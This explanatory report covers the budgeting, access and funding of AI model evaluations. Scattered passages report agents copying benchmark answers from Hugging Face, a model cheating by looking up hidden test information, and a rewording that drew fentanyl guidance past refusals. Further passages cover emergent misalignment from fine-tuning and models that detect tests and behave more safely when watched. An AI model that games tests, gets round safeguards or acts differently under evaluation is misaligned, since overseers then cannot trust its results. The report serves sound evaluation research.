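Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and copied the answer. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious failure in a real product. On one benchmark, an instruction not to guess had lowered some models' scores because they withheld correct but uncertain answers.

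The most expensive discovery was that the harness for the customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to the agent. The researchers had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results. According to the Hugging Face survey, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of that benchmark, presumably because the right response to some customers is to leave their booking alone. More rollouts would have made these scores more precise without correcting the faults.

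Testers can start these checks early. The network of government institutes advises them to start with a small run, read the transcripts, and launch the full test only once the software works. A leak of test data may show up in the first ten rollouts, which would cost about $18 at HAL's average cost per rollout.

### Shrinking the question set

Evaluators can run question-and-answer benchmarks with far fewer questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, has about 14,000 questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that 100 selected questions are enough to estimate a model's full score with an average error under 2%.

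The method draws on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and a value *a* for how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Each candidate has an ability *θ*. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Researchers first fit these values to the results of earlier models that answered every question. They then choose 100 questions that represent the rest and give them to the new model. They estimate the model's ability from its answers and use that estimate to predict how it would have done on the other 13,900.

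Much of the saving comes from accepting a less precise score. By the standard-error formula, a random sample of 300 to 400 of the 14,000 questions would also give an average error of about 2 points, so selecting the questions carefully reduces the number needed by a factor of three or four. The same is probably true of other large benchmarks. The Hugging Face survey cites work on HELM, a broad set of language tests, in which a hundredth of the computing produced nearly the same ranking of models.

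The method is hardest for small teams to use because it needs full results from many earlier models. The two researchers have no such results for papers they have only just collected. The method also assumes that a new model's strengths follow the same pattern as those of earlier models. *tinyBenchmarks* warns that choosing questions according to which ones earlier models tended to get right together can mislead when the new model specialises in one field.

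For agents, the best method in the Hugging Face survey shrinks a benchmark by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Ndzomga, who independently repeated much of HAL's work for $46,000, keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts passed. Tasks that almost every agent passes, or almost every agent fails, do little to help rank them. The ranking holds when the harness changes or newer models arrive, but a score on the remaining tasks is not a success rate for the whole benchmark.

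Agent benchmarks are hard to shorten further because each result is so noisy. An agent can fail a task through one bad step out of fifty and succeed on the next attempt, so its result on one task is a poor guide to its results on others. Agent benchmarks also have fewer tasks to cut. MMLU would still have 140 questions after a 99% cut, but a 50-task benchmark would have none. Each task that remains is still a long rollout and costs as much to run as before.

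### Other ways to save money

Reusing someone else's results can save more. According to the Hugging Face survey, developers, academics, auditors and journalists each pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish a single accuracy figure that nobody can build on. To address this, the EvalEval Coalition offers Every Eval Ever, which includes a shared format for results, software that converts logs from the common testing tools, and a public repository. HAL has also published all its logs.

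Shared logs are especially useful for comparisons because they contain the task-by-task results that pairing requires. If the first model's results on 735 papers were already public, the two researchers would need to run only the second model, and their bill would fall from $5,400 to about $1,350. They would have to use the same harness and settings, and trust the other team's marking. They also couldn't reuse results for a model that came out last week, because none would be public yet. The survey claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined, but it gives no calculation to support this.

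Some providers charge less for batches of requests that can wait several hours. This discount is useful for a test with thousands of separate one-message prompts. Batching works poorly for agents because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a fifty-step rollout would have to wait fifty times.

A monthly subscription can be much cheaper than paying by the token. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on forecasting by replaying three months of news, day by day, and asking 330 questions about what would happen next. One run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the companies' coding plans, which cost roughly $220 a month each. They think using the API instead might have cost ten times as much, though they didn't measure this. They paid by the token for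 two cheaper models, and a run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Marking the answers cost up to another $50 a run, and the news search needed a powerful graphics processor.

Subscriptions limit what a team can test. The plans gave Goel and colleagues access through the companies' own coding tools, which suited their aim of testing each model in its usual harness. A team that needs identical software for every model may have to pay the metered price. The 330 questions in one run of FutureSim provide less evidence than 330 separate tests would, because the agents kept notes and sometimes treated an earlier guess as fact, then repeated the mistake on later questions. Goel and colleagues ran each model three times, which helps show how much the results depend on chance errors like these.

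### What to test when money is short

The network's guidance leaves open which of its many recommendations a team should keep when it can't follow them all, and whether a cheaper, reduced version of an evaluation counts as good practice. Some of the advice also leaves fewer tasks for the final test. Testers who adjust their prompts and harness should do so on separate tasks, since otherwise they may tune the agent to the questions that produce its final score. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for this tuning. That would leave the two researchers with perhaps 25 of their 100 papers for the final test, and the margin of error on a 60% score would grow from about 10 points to 19. The network calls these proportions a rule of thumb, and a team this small might do better to adopt a published harness unchanged and keep all 100 papers for the final test.

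France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) advises testers to first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should begin with light testing to see whether there is any sign of an effect worth pursuing, and state the limits of the work when they report it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises this advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which also gives the network's earlier view that checks such as reading transcripts remain necessary even when resources are limited.

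Deciding first how large a difference would affect the decision can change the budget more than any of the savings above. A journal that wants a model to check its authors' code might switch suppliers only for an improvement of 15 points. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% with 80% power takes about 150 papers per model, even without pairing, or roughly $550 at HAL's average price. Testing for a five-point difference would have cost ten times as much and would not have changed the journal's choice. If the researchers start with a pilot of 20 papers, they should leave those papers out of the final score, because including them would inflate the score if the team continues only when the early results look promising. If the full test finds no clear difference, they can report that a gap of 15 points is unlikely, but not that the two models are equally good.

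## What can public access not establish?

When testers with an ordinary account get no dangerous answers from a product, several explanations are possible. The model may be unable to produce them, a filter may have blocked them, or the prompts may have been poor. The model may also have behaved better because the conversation looked like a test.

### Filters, prompts and quotas

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a customer cannot study a product's filters separately from the model behind them. Repeated refusals, like the blocked virus papers in the imaginary benchmark, are therefore weak evidence about what the model knows, and that knowledge matters if someone later finds a wording that gets past the filter. For this reason, government institutes sometimes test with the filters off.

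Even refusals by the model itself depend on how a request is worded. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in 2026, gives an example from the company's own audit. The model reliably refused ordinary requests for help making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. In one such case, it gave detailed guidance after identifying the product as fentanyl in its reasoning. An outside team that sent only plainly worded requests could have truthfully reported that the model refused them all. Anthropic's follow-up search ran for about fifty rounds with twenty automated investigators in each, which few small teams could afford.

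Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a low score may reflect a poor setup. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research professional questions, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with its native search and with the benchmark's local research framework. The model scored 15.54 percentage points higher on breadth and 6.28 higher on depth with the local framework. Both results are useful to someone choosing between the configurations, but a team that had tried only native search would have underestimated the model and couldn't have known it from the results. An outside score is therefore closer to a lower limit on ability than to a measurement of it, provided the model hasn't cheated or memorised the answers.

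Companies also limit how many requests an account can send. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says these limits may prevent outside testers from reaching statistically significant results. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. An account limited to 500 messages a day would need 60 days to run them, and the company might change the product during that time.

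### Changing products, leaked tests and unreleased models

If a hidden system prompt forbids a subject, the model can appear to know nothing about it. A router or an unannounced update can also change the model halfway through a test. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs stable access to the same model even after a newer one has replaced it, but customers have no assurance of that access.

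Testers sometimes have to change their setup to run a new model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, froze its harness at version 2.1.206 of Anthropic's Claude Code so that all the Claude models would run under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 came out after those runs finished, and the frozen version couldn't call it. The researchers used version 2.1.220 for that model alone, recorded the exception, and excluded the failed requests. Counting those requests as wrong answers would have made a software incompatibility look like a lack of ability.

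A model's training data may have included the test. This can inflate a benchmark score or make an invented situation recognisable in a test of behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues gave Claude fictional instructions to dismiss concerns about animal welfare for the sake of a corporate partner called Jones Foods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to these instructions when a prompt merely had the same format. The final version did this much less often. But when Anthropic used a second model to translate the final version's internal activity into words, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the study appeared. Such translations can be wrong, but a customer who reused the scenario would have seen only an ordinary answer about animal welfare.

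Some models never reach customers, so an outsider with an account can't prompt them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that models meant solely for internal use may escape third-party evaluation when a planned public launch triggers that evaluation. The paper proposes that evaluators work inside the company.

### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues note that no number of prompts can prove that a model is free of a given failure, and they argue that evidence from inside the model can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

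Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the tester can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, and report that the pairs tried so far matched. With white-box access, the tester can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier fails, the model may not be keeping the information it would need to tailor its answers. This is stronger evidence than matching answers, but it isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

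White-box access also helps testers find failures. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the model fail. This is harder with text than with images, since a word can't change by a tiny amount. Testers can instead alter the model's internal values, or use gradients to choose which words to replace, which can produce prompts that look like gibberish and that no person would think to try.

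Small teams can get some of this power from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. A successful attack of this kind is as good as any other counterexample, but if it fails, the closed model may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

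Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the data, and querying a finished model would have been a poor substitute.

Their paper surveys other people's research and doesn't compare both kinds of audit on the same commercial product. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and would benefit from deeper access. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also supports the conclusion, citing studies that suggest output-only testing misses risks, though it notes little agreement on how outside assessments should work.

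In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results describe how the actual system behaves, and the same method works on any model, whatever its internal design. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A study of whether hardship stories sway a model's loan decisions needs little more than those decisions. Deeper access is needed to support a claim that a model cannot do something, or will not do it however the request is worded.

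### Three levels of access

Charnock, Casper and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine these into three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, the model's reasoning, versions from during training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, topics covered in training, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance and discovery of obvious weaknesses |
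| AL2 | Fine-tuning, probabilities of output tokens, filter responses | Settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Better estimates of what the model can do, and targeted tests of its safeguards |
| AL3 | Internal values, gradients, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimates of maximum ability, and checks on the developer's claims |

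Even AL1, the lowest access level, gives evaluators far more than a customer gets. It counts as black-box access, but evaluators can switch off the filters and test a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests. Ordinary customers fall below AL1, in a category the paper calls "no external access before deployment". Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators in this category cannot reliably evaluate models. That is fair when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but too sweeping when the evaluator has documented a case in which it has one.

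Extra access can also save money. With token probabilities, available from AL2, an evaluator can read the probability of each answer to a multiple-choice question directly instead of asking the question repeatedly.

The levels are proposals, and the paper's evidence for them is uneven. Charnock and colleagues match them to standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently. They describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat tests, although AL1 and AL2 have the same 20-day minimum. In practice, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. The case for AL3 rests mainly on open-weight models, because Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

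Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked report on its filters would help attackers. An evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one who works for several companies might carry one firm's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Developers can also use temporary accounts, activity logs, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. But they admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make an interface flexible enough for a rigorous audit and secure enough to stop anyone from reconstructing the model.

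Staffing is a more mundane objection and perhaps harder to answer. Someone at the company has to set up these protections and supervise the evaluators, and a long test may delay a launch. The model may also change so much during 20 days of testing that the results no longer describe the released version. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, which could save some time by shortening negotiations. They also suggest a dedicated liaison, but the company would have to provide that person too.

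### What fine-tuning revealed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. It belongs to AL2, but some companies also sell it to customers. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for instance, has offered it for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" because narrow training had produced harmful behaviour across many subjects. Prompting the original model could not have revealed this effect of the training.

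OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They used 44 test prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and checked samples of the automated grading by hand. They also wrote training sets in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, each with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

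Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious errors. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, with failures confined to a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice then affected it about as much as it affected the ordinary version, so the effect probably doesn't depend on damage to the model's safety training. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the misalignment in a model already trained on insecure code.

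OpenAI's staff could also look for the mechanism inside GPT-4o. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, they narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered models. Customers who can fine-tune GPT-4o can't do this, but university researchers can do it with open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a University of Bonn study, applied the method to four of them. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

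These experiments show what further training can do to a model, which is a risk for companies that fine-tune one on their own data. They don't show how often ChatGPT gave malicious answers, because ordinary customers didn't use the altered models. It's less clear how often fine-tuning would cause broad misalignment by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained models on material written by people, it appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

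### When a model can tell that it is a test

Safety tests are most useful when a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models using only API access.

They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about its origin, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need or looks like someone built it to probe the model. The share of answers that point to a test gives the transcript a score from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculate the AUROC, which for a randomly chosen test transcript and a randomly chosen real one is

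P(test scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal).

Guessing would score 0.5, and perfectly separating tests from real work would score 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored its predecessors in the study. Some clues were obvious. One spreadsheet task included the words "We will also grade your final message", which Claude and Gemini treated as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 judged the task to be real work.

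The measurement is also biased. All the models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A model's apparent skill can therefore depend on who wrote the conversations in the real half of the test. The best questions also varied between models, and using a fixed set lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues choose questions for each model and partly correct for the writer's style.

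They treat their result as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The real conversations they used also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Repeating the main experiments cost $2,627 in API fees, and the search for good questions would have added about $4,600 at list prices. Testing a new benchmark can cost much less, because the team already has the transcripts from running it. With the paper's method, 100 transcripts would need about 800 readings, half of them to choose the questions. A small team can therefore find out whether its test is easy to recognise, though it's harder to find out whether that recognition affected the results.

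The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they state that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such statements into the reasoning of open-weight models and found only limited effects on their answers. But if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, editing what it writes may leave the recognition in place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues which suggests that this matters, because models that had learned about evaluations during training could behave more safely without mentioning a test.

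How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how well it can recognise a test. In tests by AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Apollo Research found that early versions of Opus 4.6 often stated that they were being tested, so the rate also depends on the test. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because it didn't think its results were much evidence either way. Anthropic published both accounts in the model's system card.

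Researchers with white-box access can adjust a model's internal values, but customers of a closed model can't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal values so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

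Good behaviour in an obviously artificial scenario is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Bad behaviour can also mislead, since a model may act recklessly because it detects that the scenario is simulated and nobody can be hurt. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how easily models can detect that a benchmark is a test, alongside its results. Where a product's output is public, outsiders can avoid the problem by counting what real users received, as several teams did with Grok's images.

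## Who supplies the access, credits and money?

A small team that tests a commercial model usually buys access from the company that made the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also give some researchers free credits to spend on their APIs. Credits don't cover salaries, so larger teams depend on foundations, governments or, more recently, investors.

### Free credits from the developers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of credits, which last 12 months and work on any model the company sells to the public. At HAL's average price, $1,000 buys about 540 agent rollouts. OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with little money, but individuals with no research affiliation don't qualify. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the credits to non-profits that do research and people affiliated with a university or other research organisation, in countries where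 the API is sold.

OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and usually issues the credits four to six weeks after each review ends. A researcher who applies in early April might be able to start in August. The delay matters little for a long study of bias, but it means a team can't test a new model in its first weeks unless it already has credits or pays for its own access. OpenAI doesn't extend expired credits or transfer them when a researcher changes university, though it accepts new applications.

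Anthropic also normally gives $1,000, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). It reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't explain rejections. It supports only work on AI safety and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) that it considers high priority, so a team that wanted to check Claude's translations into Kiswahili would probably have to pay. OpenAI's list of interests is broader and includes fairness, effects on society and ways to misuse its API.

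Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes a programme for academics, including PhD students, that provides credits and higher rate limits. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's documentation, still listed it in June 2026. The higher limits could help a team more than the credits would if it needs 30,000 trials to rule out a rare failure. Google also gives academics credits for its cloud computers, which can run open-weight models. It asks applicants for a research proposal and a cost estimate, and promises a decision in six to eight weeks (Google, *Application guidelines*).

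Some universities supply access. The University of Oxford offers its researchers up to $50 of OpenAI usage over six months, according to its *API access* page. That is enough for about 27 average rollouts or nine repeats of the $5.35 experiment on hardship stories. OpenAI also has a free ChatGPT scheme for academics, which R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes as help for scientists who use the product in their work, separate from the API credits.

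Researchers with free credits must follow the same rules as paying customers. Anthropic takes action against any organisation whose prompts break its usage policy too often, even one studying how to break safeguards. It directs such researchers to its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults, or to an Anthropic employee if they already work closely with one. OpenAI invites proposals on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) but still holds researchers to its usage policies. It tells those who lose their accounts by mistake to appeal.

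Credits also don't keep an old model available. Anthropic lets some researchers use certain retired models, but they must apply separately and pay the standard price. A team that wants to repeat last year's test may therefore need the company's permission as well as money.

### What the European code promises

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promises outside evaluators more than these programmes do. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

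Companies that sign this chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They must also provide the model's written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip this if it has shown that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the Code's full risk process. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

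The companies also agree not to sue these evaluators, cut off their access or otherwise retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. The promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has admitted, so a journalist with an ordinary account would be unwise to rely on it.

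OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The public credit programmes don't provide the access that the Code describes. OpenAI limits its credits to public models, and Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". The companies could still meet their commitment in other ways. But the word "adequate" gives them a lot of discretion, and a company could argue that three or four well-known partners are enough.

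### Grants, public computing and investors

Foundations give far larger sums than the credit programmes. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a call for evaluation projects until April 2025. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million, for work lasting six months to two years. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted to start an organisation. An earlier call funded benchmarks that government institutes later used on unreleased models.

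The smallest of those typical grants is 200 times the size of OpenAI's standard award. The two researchers with 100 papers would need about $5,400 to distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65%. That is more than a company's credits would cover and far less than a foundation of this size usually gives. They could apply to several smaller sources or pay for it themselves.

Foundations also choose which subjects to support. Open Philanthropy wanted new benchmarks only if they tested agents for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as conducting cyberattacks or undermining human oversight. A study of what chatbots tell teenagers about dieting would not have qualified. Such preferences can shape what the public learns about AI even if no funder asks a researcher to change a result.

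Public money comes mainly as research grants and computing time. In the United States, for example, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives academics access to processors. This helps teams run or alter open-weight models, but it doesn't give them the weights of closed ones. Governments have also asked outsiders directly for tests. Britain's AISI ran a call for evaluations of extreme risks, which had closed by the time Open Philanthropy issued its own call.

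The best-known evaluators have raised much more in 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. These figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But the growth is large even by METR's own expectations, since its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of METR's three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

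Some of METR's earlier money came through a joint project with RAND. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organiser TED, had committed about $38 million to the two organisations to build evaluation tools and test new models before release.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. According to CNBC, it had grown that year from eight employees to about 30. Unlike grant-makers, its investors will expect a return, so Vals has to find customers.

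METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Still, $71 million is 71,000 times the usual credit award, so an individual can't match METR's tests of long agent tasks and would do better to study something that needs few rollouts.

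### Does the money change the results?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Even without falsifying anything, an evaluator with that worry might choose an easier test, describe a bad result more gently or avoid a subject.

Much of the evidence that payment can bias evaluators comes from other industries. The main example in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives push results in management's favour. AI evaluators may well respond to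 payment in the same way, but we can't tell from the auditing studies how large the effect is for them.

Evaluators that depend on a company's goodwill sometimes still publish bad news about it. METR has an interest in keeping its access to OpenAI's unreleased models, yet it reported that one of them had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by looking up hidden information. It also investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, without taking payment from OpenAI. However, published reports don't show what an evaluator decided not to study. A better test would be to give the same model and questions to paid and unpaid teams and compare their conclusions.

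The best-known dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day in a note added to its paper, but many people, including some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, learned of it only in January.

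Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu then explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was keeping back a set that OpenAI could not access.

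Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for caution about the 25% score: OpenAI had run the test itself, o3 had used much more computing power than earlier models, and OpenAI had access to the benchmark. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that the first came from memorised answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a different harness and a revised set of problems.

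There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch scored o3 generously. But a funder that has the answers has an advantage over its rivals even if the evaluator does nothing wrong, so readers needed to know about the arrangement when they saw the score. Epoch has since published who paid for the benchmark and what OpenAI can see.

Withholding some problems from the developer is a sensible precaution, but it can detect only a large advantage from having seen the others. If an evaluator withholds 50 problems and a model solves a quarter of them, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. If the model scored 35% on the problems its developer had seen and 25% on the withheld ones, the difference might just be chance.

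### Who controls the equipment?

Adan and colleagues study dependence more broadly, using a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). They divide power into authority over a test's design and authority over the computing, data, money and models it needs. Access means the terms on which someone else supplies those resources, including when the supply ends. Adequacy means the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the model. They then assess how much independence these arrangements leave the evaluator.

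A search for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 found more than 200 candidate sources, and twelve projects with enough documentation were selected. Three researchers classified each project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Who designed the work | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
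| Outsiders, or outsiders with Kenyan researchers | Outsiders | Two international safety exercises, a medical chatbot study, a fetal ultrasound study | None or minimal in the exercises; not assessed in the medical studies |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Shared | Lelapa's language model benchmark | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird's speech recognition study, SAfriSenti | High |
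| African team | No models run | A critique of a health benchmark, a review of AI in Rwandan universities | Covers the analysis only |

Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura benchmark and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors had ties to a model provider. IrokoBench combined five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. None of the five capability benchmarks had secured computing beyond the current project, so the teams had no guarantee that they could test the next generation of models.

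A team can control its own resources without spending much, but inexpensive hardware doesn't by itself give the people who supply data control of a study. The SAfriSenti team used its universities' hardware and some rented cloud computing, without outside funding, though it relied on volunteers to label its data. The ultrasound study ran on a single consumer graphics card. African hospitals supplied scans, but researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis.

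The two projects with high independence offer limited guidance on testing a commercial chatbot. Sunbird's project studied speech recognition, and none of the twelve teams reported access to the internals of a closed model. Even with a secure grant, a group monitoring ChatGPT for five years would need OpenAI to keep selling it access.

Adan and colleagues also checked whether poverty alone explained the pattern. In three joint exercises by government institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them, although Canada is rich. The records don't show whether Canada wanted a larger role. In the most recent exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice such errors had little control over the scoring tools.

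They recommend that partners in joint tests receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also want governments to fund permanent institutions in Africa, and developers to offer access that researchers can renew over several years, whereas a standard credit award lasts only 12 months.

### Paying through a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Each leading company would put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. In 2025 they estimated each leading company's spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. They compare the idea to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 businessmen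 founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal brewery explosion in 1865.

An independent non-profit would manage the fund, and evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. The plan would also set up a protected way to report interference and would penalize companies that retaliate. These rules would make it much harder for a company to punish an evaluator by giving the next contract to someone else.

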